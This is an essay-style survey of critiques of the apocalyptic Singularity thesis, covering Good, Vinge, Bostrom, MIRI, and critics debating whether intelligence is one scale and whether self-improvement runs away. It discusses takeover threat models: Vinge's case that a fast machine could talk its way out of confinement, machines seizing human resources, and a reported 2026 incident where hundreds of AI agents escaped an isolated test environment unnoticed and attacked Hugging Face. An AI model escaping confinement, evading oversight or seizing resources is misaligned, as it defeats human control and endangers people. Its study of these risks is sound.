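# Critiques of the apocalyptic Singularity, and the co-evolution of humans and machines

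## The Singularity and the argument that it ends in disaster

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually machine intelligence, changes so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) did most to popularize the term, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Some who took up the idea expect people to share in the new intelligence and escape disease and ageing. Others hold the apocalyptic view, in which machines outpace people, pursue goals of their own, and destroy or permanently overpower their makers.

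### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense survives only at second hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence of a long article about von Neumann's mathematics. He does not date it or make clear which of the two men supplied the word, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

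The British mathematician Irving John Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had built a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Whether that led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

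A few years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; many writers date it to 1965) gave the argument the form people still quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

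An article in Gizmodo points out that quotations of this passage almost always omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was urging people to build it, and he put the warning in a subordinate clause.

Vinge combined von Neumann's remark with Good's definition. He observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the event. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. He named four ways such intelligence might arise. A computer might "wake up", a large network might wake up together with its users, an interface might become so close that its user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

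Vinge devotes much of his paper to why nobody could prevent the Singularity or contain a superhuman machine. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban in one place would only let someone else get there first. Confinement would fail too, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine plainly weaker than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Vinge counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results, and he was not sure it was the most frightening one.

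He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate design work as it grew more complex. People would have some very powerful computers, but there would be no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated trends such as the number of computations per second that a fixed sum buys, and predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. He also gave the best-known optimistic account of the Singularity, in which human biology merges with technology.

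The philosopher Nick Bostrom was far less interested in dates. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he thought a breakthrough was somewhat likely within the century, but his argument did not depend on one being near. He asked what would happen once somebody had built a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. The book supported the case for danger with a model of how fast such a system might improve and two general claims about goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

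On this reasoning, a machine does not have to be hostile to cause a disaster. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report written for policy makers after years of conferences on the subject, Amnon Eden (2016) found that nearly every careful account of the Singularity rejects the robot uprising seen in films. The danger in those accounts is a machine that pursues some other aim without regard for how it affects people.

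### Three meanings of one word

By this time "Singularity" stood for several claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI who has since become the best-known defender of the apocalyptic account, sorted them into three schools, each with a moderate and a strong form.

Kurzweil's school of thought, accelerating change, holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. According to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

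Vinge's school is called the event horizon school, after the boundary of a black hole, which hides everything inside it. Its proponents argue that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will be different in kind once something cleverer takes over. In the strong form of the argument, nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it will move, a person would have to play as well as it does.

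Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong form compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is k, one improvement eventually produces a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, counting itself. If k is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10. If k is 1.1, the total passes 10 at the eighth term and keeps rising until something outside the loop, such as the laws of physics, stops it.

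Yudkowsky's main point was that the three moderate claims support one another, while the strong ones contradict one another. Extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, since progress would outpace the old trend once machines did the inventing.

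The word also has a mathematical sense. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Tim Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate and stays finite at every date, whereas in hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the quantity grows, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues add that most people now use "Singularity" for any very rapid take-off of AI, whether or not the growth is hyperbolic. Eden thinks the metaphor originally came from black holes, not mathematics.

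This looseness mattered in 2026, when several heads of technology companies declared that the Singularity had come. The Week, in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI believed it had arrived, a few weeks after Elon Musk wrote the same on X. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was in the "foothills" of the Singularity, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed the talk as made up.

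The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that, so far as he knew, none of the people making the claim had defined the term. He then tried several definitions. If the Singularity means growth beyond human control, people can still switch the machines off, and mainly greed stops them. If it means a merger of brains and computers, that has plainly not happened. If it means that nobody can see ahead any longer, he did not think that had happened either. He tested Good's definition, a machine far beyond any human, against ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months before. An AI as good as the best humans should manage these tasks, but by his count current systems could do no more than two.

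That last figure is Marcus's own count, and the field moves so fast that it may soon be out of date. His complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Researchers can use measurements to check whether AI research has begun to speed itself up, but they can't check the event-horizon claim in the same way. Bostrom, whose comments The Week also reported, compared the present to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the horizon without noticing any change. He saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of producing better AI systems, which then do that work better still. He also noted that today's systems cannot go on learning as they work; each is like a brilliant recruit whose every day is the first day on the job. If he is right about the horizon, Altman's and Marcus's confidence is weak evidence of whether people have crossed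 it.

### The hopeful version

Eden holds that all careful accounts of the Singularity share three elements: acceleration, a break with the past, and superintelligence. They differ on who becomes superintelligent. In one scenario it is a new kind of software mind, and the usual forecast is grim. In the other, people enhance themselves with their own technology and are usually expected to overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blames much of the confusion in the debate on writers who mix up the two scenarios.

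Vinge discussed both in the same paper. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier way to create superhuman minds than building them from scratch, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His proposed projects included chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a computer. The most he thought anyone could ask for was that humans would become "their own successors" and that those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly.

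Vinge, who popularized the term "Singularity", had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. People also carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with "fang and talon" at its core. His hopeful version of the Singularity differs from the apocalyptic one chiefly in that humans themselves become more intelligent. Both versions assume that intelligence can soon rise far above the present human level.

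### The argument in five premises

The apocalyptic account has no agreed version. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their AI work endangers the world, complain that they want to answer the charge but can find no standard argument to respond to. Taken together, though, the writings from Good onwards rest on five claims.

1. Intelligence is one quantity, and machines can pass people on it.
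2. Self-improvement makes that quantity grow explosively.
3. The machines' aims part from human aims.
4. People and machines remain two separate parties, and the human party hardly changes.
5. The stronger party's aims prevail, and the result is human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

Premises 1 and 2 imply a gap in ability between people and machines. Premise 3 turns that gap into a conflict, and premise 5 determines the outcome. The argument also needs premise 4, which is easy to overlook because it is usually left unstated. If people change as fast as their machines do, or if the two merge, there may be no gap and no opponent for people to lose to.

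Good accepted the first two premises but left the third open, because he thought designers could give machines the aim of serving people. Vinge also accepted the first two, feared that the third and fifth were true, and said the fourth might be false.

### The case as its defenders now make it

Barnett and colleagues regard *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) as the text closest to a canonical case for doom. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has argued for the book's position longer than almost anyone, and Nate Soares is its president. According to *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider it easy to predict that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default.

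*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, outlines their argument, which takes four chapters. They argue that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, that no human would have intended or asked for those ends, that the machines would achieve them better by taking the resources people use to survive, and that they would have the means to do it.

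MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* argues that an artificial superintelligence could cause disaster without hating people or wanting to rule them. It would only need to be competent at reaching its goals. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, so a system without worthwhile goals of its own would try to acquire and control all resources, including those that keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this literally, and imagine machines covering the Earth's surface with infrastructure until the waste heat boils the oceans. They compare human resistance to a chess game between the best human player and a modern program, which the program would win easily.

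Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the institute's case in much the same order in *The Problem*. They argue that human-level ability is not a ceiling, that a superintelligence would very likely behave in a goal-directed way, that its goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building one would be lethally dangerous. They propose that governments halt development. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

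That figure is a judgement by people who already accept the argument, and others who worry about the same outcome give much lower ones. The newsletter Telling the Future quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Hubinger's covers ten years, while MIRI's has no date and applies only if governments fail to act. Even so, the gap between them shows that people who share the concern can disagree widely about the odds.

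The modern case depends mainly on premises 3 and 5, the claims that the aims diverge and that the machines win. Premise 2 matters less than it did to Good. No heading in *The Problem* mentions an explosion, and the argument would still work if human engineers had improved the system by ordinary means, as long as it ended up far enough ahead. Showing that self-improvement must be slow would therefore weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case but not refute it.

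They have also tried to rely on a weaker version of premise 1. They write that the lack of a precise definition of intelligence would protect nobody, just as somebody caught in a forest fire burns whether or not he understands the chemistry of fire. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger disappears if the word is vague. But it does not show that there is one thing, however vaguely defined, that a machine could have far more of than people do, enough to beat them at everything that counts.

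### Which critics reject which premise

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney dispute premise 1. In remarks reported by The Week, they argue that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. Because it talks like a person, people are quick to imagine a mind catching up with theirs. Marcus likewise calls intelligence multidimensional. He does not rule out superintelligence one day, but he doubts that future generations will identify any single moment as the Singularity.

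Objections to premise 2 are mostly about limits. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in natural, finite systems usually bends such a curve into an S long before it approaches infinity. They do not reject the premise outright, since nobody knows where friction would set in for AI research, and they think progress may keep accelerating for years. Eden reports a narrower objection from the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to treat the step as more important than earlier leaps in complexity in the history of the universe.

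Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares focus on premises 3 and 5. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled and perhaps cannot. The reviewer asks how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers want (premise 3) and whether an AI with other aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity (premise 5). Barnett and colleagues find that the book offers less evidence than its title would lead a reader to expect.

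Marcus's remark that people can still switch the machines off also challenges premise 5. His example is a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Marcus points out that a person at OpenAI had launched the exercise and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. Both points are fair, but *Telling the Future* says that hundreds of agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment without anyone noticing, and people can use an off switch only if they know they need to.

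Other writers accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but think that the apocalyptic account covers too few dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by AI as one danger among many. Another is takeover by the people who control the superintelligence. In that case, most of humanity could lose control of its future even if the machines' aims matched those of their owners.

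Fewer critics dispute premise 4. Kurzweil rejects it when he predicts a merger, and so does everyone who holds that people and machines shape each other as they develop. The Lawfare review also bears on it by asking what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares picture humanity as it is today facing a finished superintelligence. But if years of weaker systems come first, people, firms and governments may have changed by the time they face such a machine, with AI already at work in most of what they do. That could leave them better defended or more dependent, and Vinge's doubts about amplified people are a reason not to assume they would be better defended.

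## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Premise 1 combines two claims. The first is that intelligence is a quantity, so any two minds can be compared by how much of it they have. The second is that machines can have more of it than people. Critics mostly attack the first claim, and several accept some version of the second.

General intelligence means ability that carries over from one kind of task to many others. The best-known formal definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the formula as a sum:

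Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment it might face, V is how well the agent can expect to do there, and w is that environment's weight in the total, which is greater for simpler environments. Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the result is a number between zero and one, and that in theory there is a best possible agent.

The ranking of two agents can depend on how much weight each environment gets. Suppose there are only two environments, chess and finding food in a forest. One agent scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 in the forest, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. If chess has 70% of the weight, the first agent wins by 0.69 to 0.46. If the forest has 70%, the second wins by 0.54 to 0.41. An agent ranks higher under every choice of weights only if it does at least as well as its rival in every environment and better in at least one.

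The definition also combines properties that a system can have separately. A pocket calculator has speed but hardly any breadth. A system that has practised thousands of tasks has breadth, yet it may need far more practice than a child to learn another. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose work Oldenburg and colleagues discuss, thinks we should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. People and current AI models differ sharply in this respect. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Riemer and Peter explain that training fixes a language model's internal settings before anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards, so it had learned nothing from the break-in.

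### Speed and intelligence

Electronic circuits run far faster than nerve cells, and some believers in the Singularity expect superintelligence for that reason. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) replies, adapting an example from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh sees no clear reason why a higher clock speed would replace them.

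Hutter takes the point further with a simulated society. If its computers run twice as fast, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, and the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. This could continue without limit, producing a speed explosion in which no inhabitant became any cleverer. The result changes if only one inhabitant speeds up. She gets less new information for each hour of her own thinking but has more time to reflect on it, so she seems to everyone around her to make better decisions. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

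The dog example is therefore a good answer to anyone who argues straight from faster chips to superintelligence, but it does little to address the fear of a machine that is already competent. An engineer with a thousand hours for every hour her opponent gets has a large advantage, whether or not we call it intelligence. Vinge relied on this advantage when he argued that nobody could confine a fast machine.

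The example also assumes that people are more intelligent than dogs. Hutter agrees, and adds that dogs are more intelligent than worms, even though nobody can pinpoint why. Walsh himself places people on a wide spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted there would be runaway growth.

Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He calls this a quibble, but it is more serious than that. Hutter illustrates the problem with a chess program whose strength, I, climbs steadily towards 1, which represents perfect play. If the same strength is reported as 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 gets 10, one at 0.99 gets 100, and one at 0.999 gets 1,000. These figures grow without limit while the chess gets only slightly better.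 Both scales rank the programs in the same order, but a claim such as "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" depends on the scale, so anyone who makes it has to justify the unit.

### Minds as bundles of abilities

Other critics deny that intelligence can be ranked on one scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which rose from fish to reptiles to mammals. Every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

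Kelly adds the engineering argument that no design can be the best at everything, because each improvement makes something else worse, and that a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does.

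The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. People have gadgets for finding food and winning friends, while computers have others for simulating the climate or sorting millions of records. On this view, it is nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. Riemer and Peter reach the same conclusion from the fact that humans have bodies. They argue that human goals come from having to eat, sleep and belong, and that people learn continuously by acting and seeing what happens, whereas a language model between prompts is a "static mathematical object". The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, considers talk of intelligence as one-dimensional "actively harmful" to understanding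 either human or machine intelligence.

These arguments work well against the idea that intelligence can be ranked on one scale, but they are less reassuring than Kelly suggests. No single machine outdoes a person at every physical task, yet machines have taken over most of the heavy lifting. People who had to compete with AI would face all AI systems together, including ones that pass a calculation to one program and a search to another. The argument from trade-offs also assumes a fixed budget, but a car designer with twice the money can often improve both the engine and the brakes.

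Oldenburg and colleagues call the two camps realists and pluralists, and they note a problem with pluralism. A desert ant finds its way home across bare ground by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would not work in a forest. Pluralists refuse to rank the ant against an animal that steers by landmarks. But if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. People worried about AI would then do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, a question that remains whether or not intelligence can be ranked on one scale.

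### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The most detailed reply to Pinker's view came in autumn 2026. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined and published an open letter. He began by complaining that prophets of doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He also discussed motives and the limits of knowledge, which bear on premises 3 and 5.

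Alexander answered that he needs nothing so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that some later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass people. He reminded Pinker of a debate in 2022, when Marcus had noticed that models at the time could not say how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. Pinker had doubted Alexander's prediction that larger models would overcome such failures, but they did. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

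Alexander also cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which purports to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person because size has many dimensions. For example, a snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a lot of surface but little substance. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person, and Alexander concludes that vague words can still be perfectly clear in extreme cases.

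The joke works because the ship is longer, taller, wider and heavier, so it is bigger no matter how much each measure counts. Alexander says the same of GPT-6 and GPT-2, and he seems to be right about that pair. But a current model and a person each do better at some things, as Alexander concedes. He calls this "spikiness" and expects that as models improve, even their weakest abilities will overtake people's. That may well happen, but it is a forecast about progress, which no argument about the meaning of "intelligence" can establish or rule out.

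The exchange also concerns *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests, which summarizes statistically the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. When Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2022 over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*. Pinker replies in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* (Hanania) that *g* is useful for comparing people but irrelevant to AI. He notes that cars with better engines often have better sound systems, and that good swimmers are on average better fencers. In his view, such correlations don't explain how an engine works and can't be extrapolated to a "superathlete".

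Alexander replies that the pattern is not limited to people. He cites studies that found a general factor in rats and across primate species. He also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which one factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in language models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. If he is right about the animals, Kelly overstated his case, though a general factor among primates is not enough to rank an octopus on the same scale.

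### How the Epoch index turns many tests into one number

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. The model has one number for the ability of each AI system, C, and two for each benchmark, or standard test: its difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. The predicted score is

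1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A system with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 140 should score 27%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. Two systems that never took the same test can still get comparable ability estimates, as long as other systems took tests in common with both.

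In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch scores OpenAI's newest model at 167 and GPT-5, released thirteen months earlier, at 150. The 17-point difference predicts how much better GPT-6 Astra will do on a given test. But Epoch chose the scale's zero and unit by convention, much as Celsius did for temperature, so the difference does not mean that the model is 11% more intelligent.

The formula assumes one dimension of ability, so the index cannot prove that there is only one. The evidence for a common factor comes from how well a single number predicts the scores, and Ruan and colleagues' 80% figure suggests that it predicts them well. Either one underlying capacity or the way companies build models would explain why the scores move together. Each generation of models gets more computing power and more data, which raises many separate skills at once, just as a larger budget improves a car's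 engine and its sound system. Alexander believes there is one underlying capacity because many skills improved though nobody specifically trained them. The apocalyptic argument does not depend on which explanation is right, because if bigger budgets keep raising every skill, it makes little practical difference whether the skills have one source.

Benchmarks are also a biased sample, because testers prefer short tasks with clear answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has overtaken human experts mainly on such tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. It reports that in July 2026 humans still had decisive advantages in staying reliable over long tasks, solving truly novel problems, knowing how far to trust their own answers, and learning from few examples.

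Some of these advantages may not last. Chollet's ARC tests try to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and people can solve every environment in the latest version, ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The rise supports Alexander's forecast about weak spots. But the scores also depend on the surrounding software, which can make the same model look well below people or level with them.

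Bostrom's complaint about continual learning still applies, because each new user starts with the same fixed network. A person with ten years in a job has something that no current benchmark measures.

### One person or all of humanity

"Human level" is vague too. Walsh asks whether a machine has to surpass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived before the runaway begins. An article in The Conversation, written around 2013, objects to using any single person as the standard. The individual human brain has hardly changed in 100,000 years, so a machine might soon overtake it. But people have pooled their knowledge since they first used language, and they have since added papyrus, the abacus, the printing press and the internet. The Singularity looks much further off if machines have to surpass this combined intelligence, which the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen calls the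 "Global Brain". More recently, The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* called the usual comparison a category error, because human intelligence comes from cooperation.

The older article relies on the clumsiness of football-playing robots in 2013, which proves little now, but it is right to compare machines with organisations rather than individuals. No individual runs a power grid or an army. To overpower humanity, a machine would have to outdo organisations with specialists, records and equipment, which is far harder than beating the best chess player or programmer.

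Counting this as a human lead has two problems. First, machines can pool their abilities too. A company can run many copies of one model, each trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, so both sides of the comparison already have much of humanity's written knowledge. Second, the article includes AI among the tools that make people collectively smarter. That is fair as long as the tools do what people want, but when the question is whether they might turn against people, counting them on the human side assumes the answer.

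### How much of premise 1 the argument needs

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the argument without defining intelligence. According to Hutter's summary of his 2010 article, Chalmers assumes only that something like intelligence exists and that many mental capacities correlate with it. Those capacities might increase explosively, and if they do, intelligence might too. The capacity that matters most is skill at designing AI systems. A machine with more of this skill than its makers could build a successor with even more, even if it was very bad at other tasks, such as folding laundry.

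This version avoids most of the objections from Kelly, Pinker, and Riemer and Peter, because skill at AI design can be tested without ranking all minds on one scale. Hutter mostly agrees with Chalmers but finds that the argument leaves unclear what a society of such machines would be like. The argument also depends heavily on the correlation between skill at AI design and other abilities. Without it, the process might produce a brilliant designer of AI that was no better than today's systems at persuasion, strategy or running a factory, and such a machine would have trouble overpowering people. Scores on present tests do rise together, which is some reason to expect the correlation to continue. Pinker's superathlete is a reason for caution, because a pattern among existing models may not hold for models far outside their range.

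Intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. Nobody has a unit for such a scale, and people and current models each do well at some tasks the other does badly. But a defender of the apocalyptic account can drop the single scale and claim only that machines will surpass people at particular abilities, and that enough of these abilities will improve together to decide a conflict between them. The defender then has to name the abilities. Designing better AI is the obvious first candidate, since it might lead to the others.

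## Whether self-improvement would bring runaway growth

Premise 2 holds that AI systems will repeatedly design better AI systems, with gains that stay as large or grow, and arrive faster, until human intelligence is far behind. Few people deny that a machine could help build its successor. The dispute is about how the gains would change from one generation to the next. Better designers get more done, but the work also gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

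### Chalmers's chain of machines

Chalmers (2010) gave Good's argument its most careful form in *The Singularity*. He defines one step as the difference in intelligence between the first superhuman machine and its makers. He argues that if each machine builds a successor at least one step above itself, enough steps will lead to superintelligence. By his definition, a superintelligence must be as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

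The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He says the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

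Steady and shrinking gains lead to very different results. If every generation is 10% better than the last, a hundred generations multiply the starting level almost 14,000 times. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the level never rises more than about 21% above the start. Walsh makes the same point with a system whose gains also halve each time, so it never gets past double its original intelligence. Such a system could keep improving itself forever without becoming much of a threat.

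Chalmers's argument works even if the thesis holds for only a hundred steps, provided they add up to superintelligence. He also describes a second loop, the speed explosion, which can run alongside the first. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would cut this short, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

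His evidence for proportionality is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average human and suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated a person who designed a computer from one who designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example depends on confusing intelligence with design ability. Restating it in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

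Thorstad is right that one man's career cannot support a law about all future machines. The proportionality thesis is therefore unproven, though it could still be true.

### Bostrom's formula

In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the loop as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Design effort will probably increase as machines contribute to it, so whether growth runs away depends on whether recalcitrance increases too.

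In the simplest case, a machine does all its own design work, and its design effort equals its intelligence, I. Intelligence starts at 1 and changes at a rate I′, with time in arbitrary units.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | Time until I = 2 | Time until I = 10 | Time until I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (each unit costs more) | I′ = 1 | linear | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| 1 (constant cost) | I′ = I | exponential | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
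| 1/I (each unit costs less) | I′ = I² | hyperbolic | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With recalcitrance at 1/I, intelligence at time t is 1/(1 − t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. With recalcitrance equal to I, the machine keeps getting better at design, but its extra ability only offsets the increasing difficulty of the work. The three machines start out identical and differ only in how the difficulty of progress changes.

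Bostrom's own model is slightly different, because people keep contributing. He supposes that before the machine can help, a constant human effort doubles its capacity every 18 months, which he considers roughly in line with the history of hardware and software. This implies a recalcitrance of 1/I. In the model, capacity doubles in the 7.5 months after the crossover, the point at which the machine's own design effort begins to exceed everyone else's. It has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months after the crossover and becomes infinite at 18 months.

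Bostrom presents these dates as an illustration. He expects the assumption about recalcitrance to fail near the physical limits, if not sooner, and admits that nobody has worked out the shape of the real curve. He still considers a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a medium one (months to years) more likely than a slow one.

Accelerating growth would also widen the gap in intelligence between competitors, which would stay constant if growth were linear. Bostrom imagines two projects six months apart, each of which needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

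### The economists' condition

Economists have found a way to study the loop without having to measure intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay on the mathematics of recursive self-improvement, traces it to an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of technology. In simplified form it is

A′ ∝ L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, A′ is its rate of change, L is the number of researchers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas running out. The larger β is, the harder each further percentage gain becomes. A fixed number of researchers can't produce even exponential growth under this equation. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to an exponentially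 growing population, which supplied ever more researchers.

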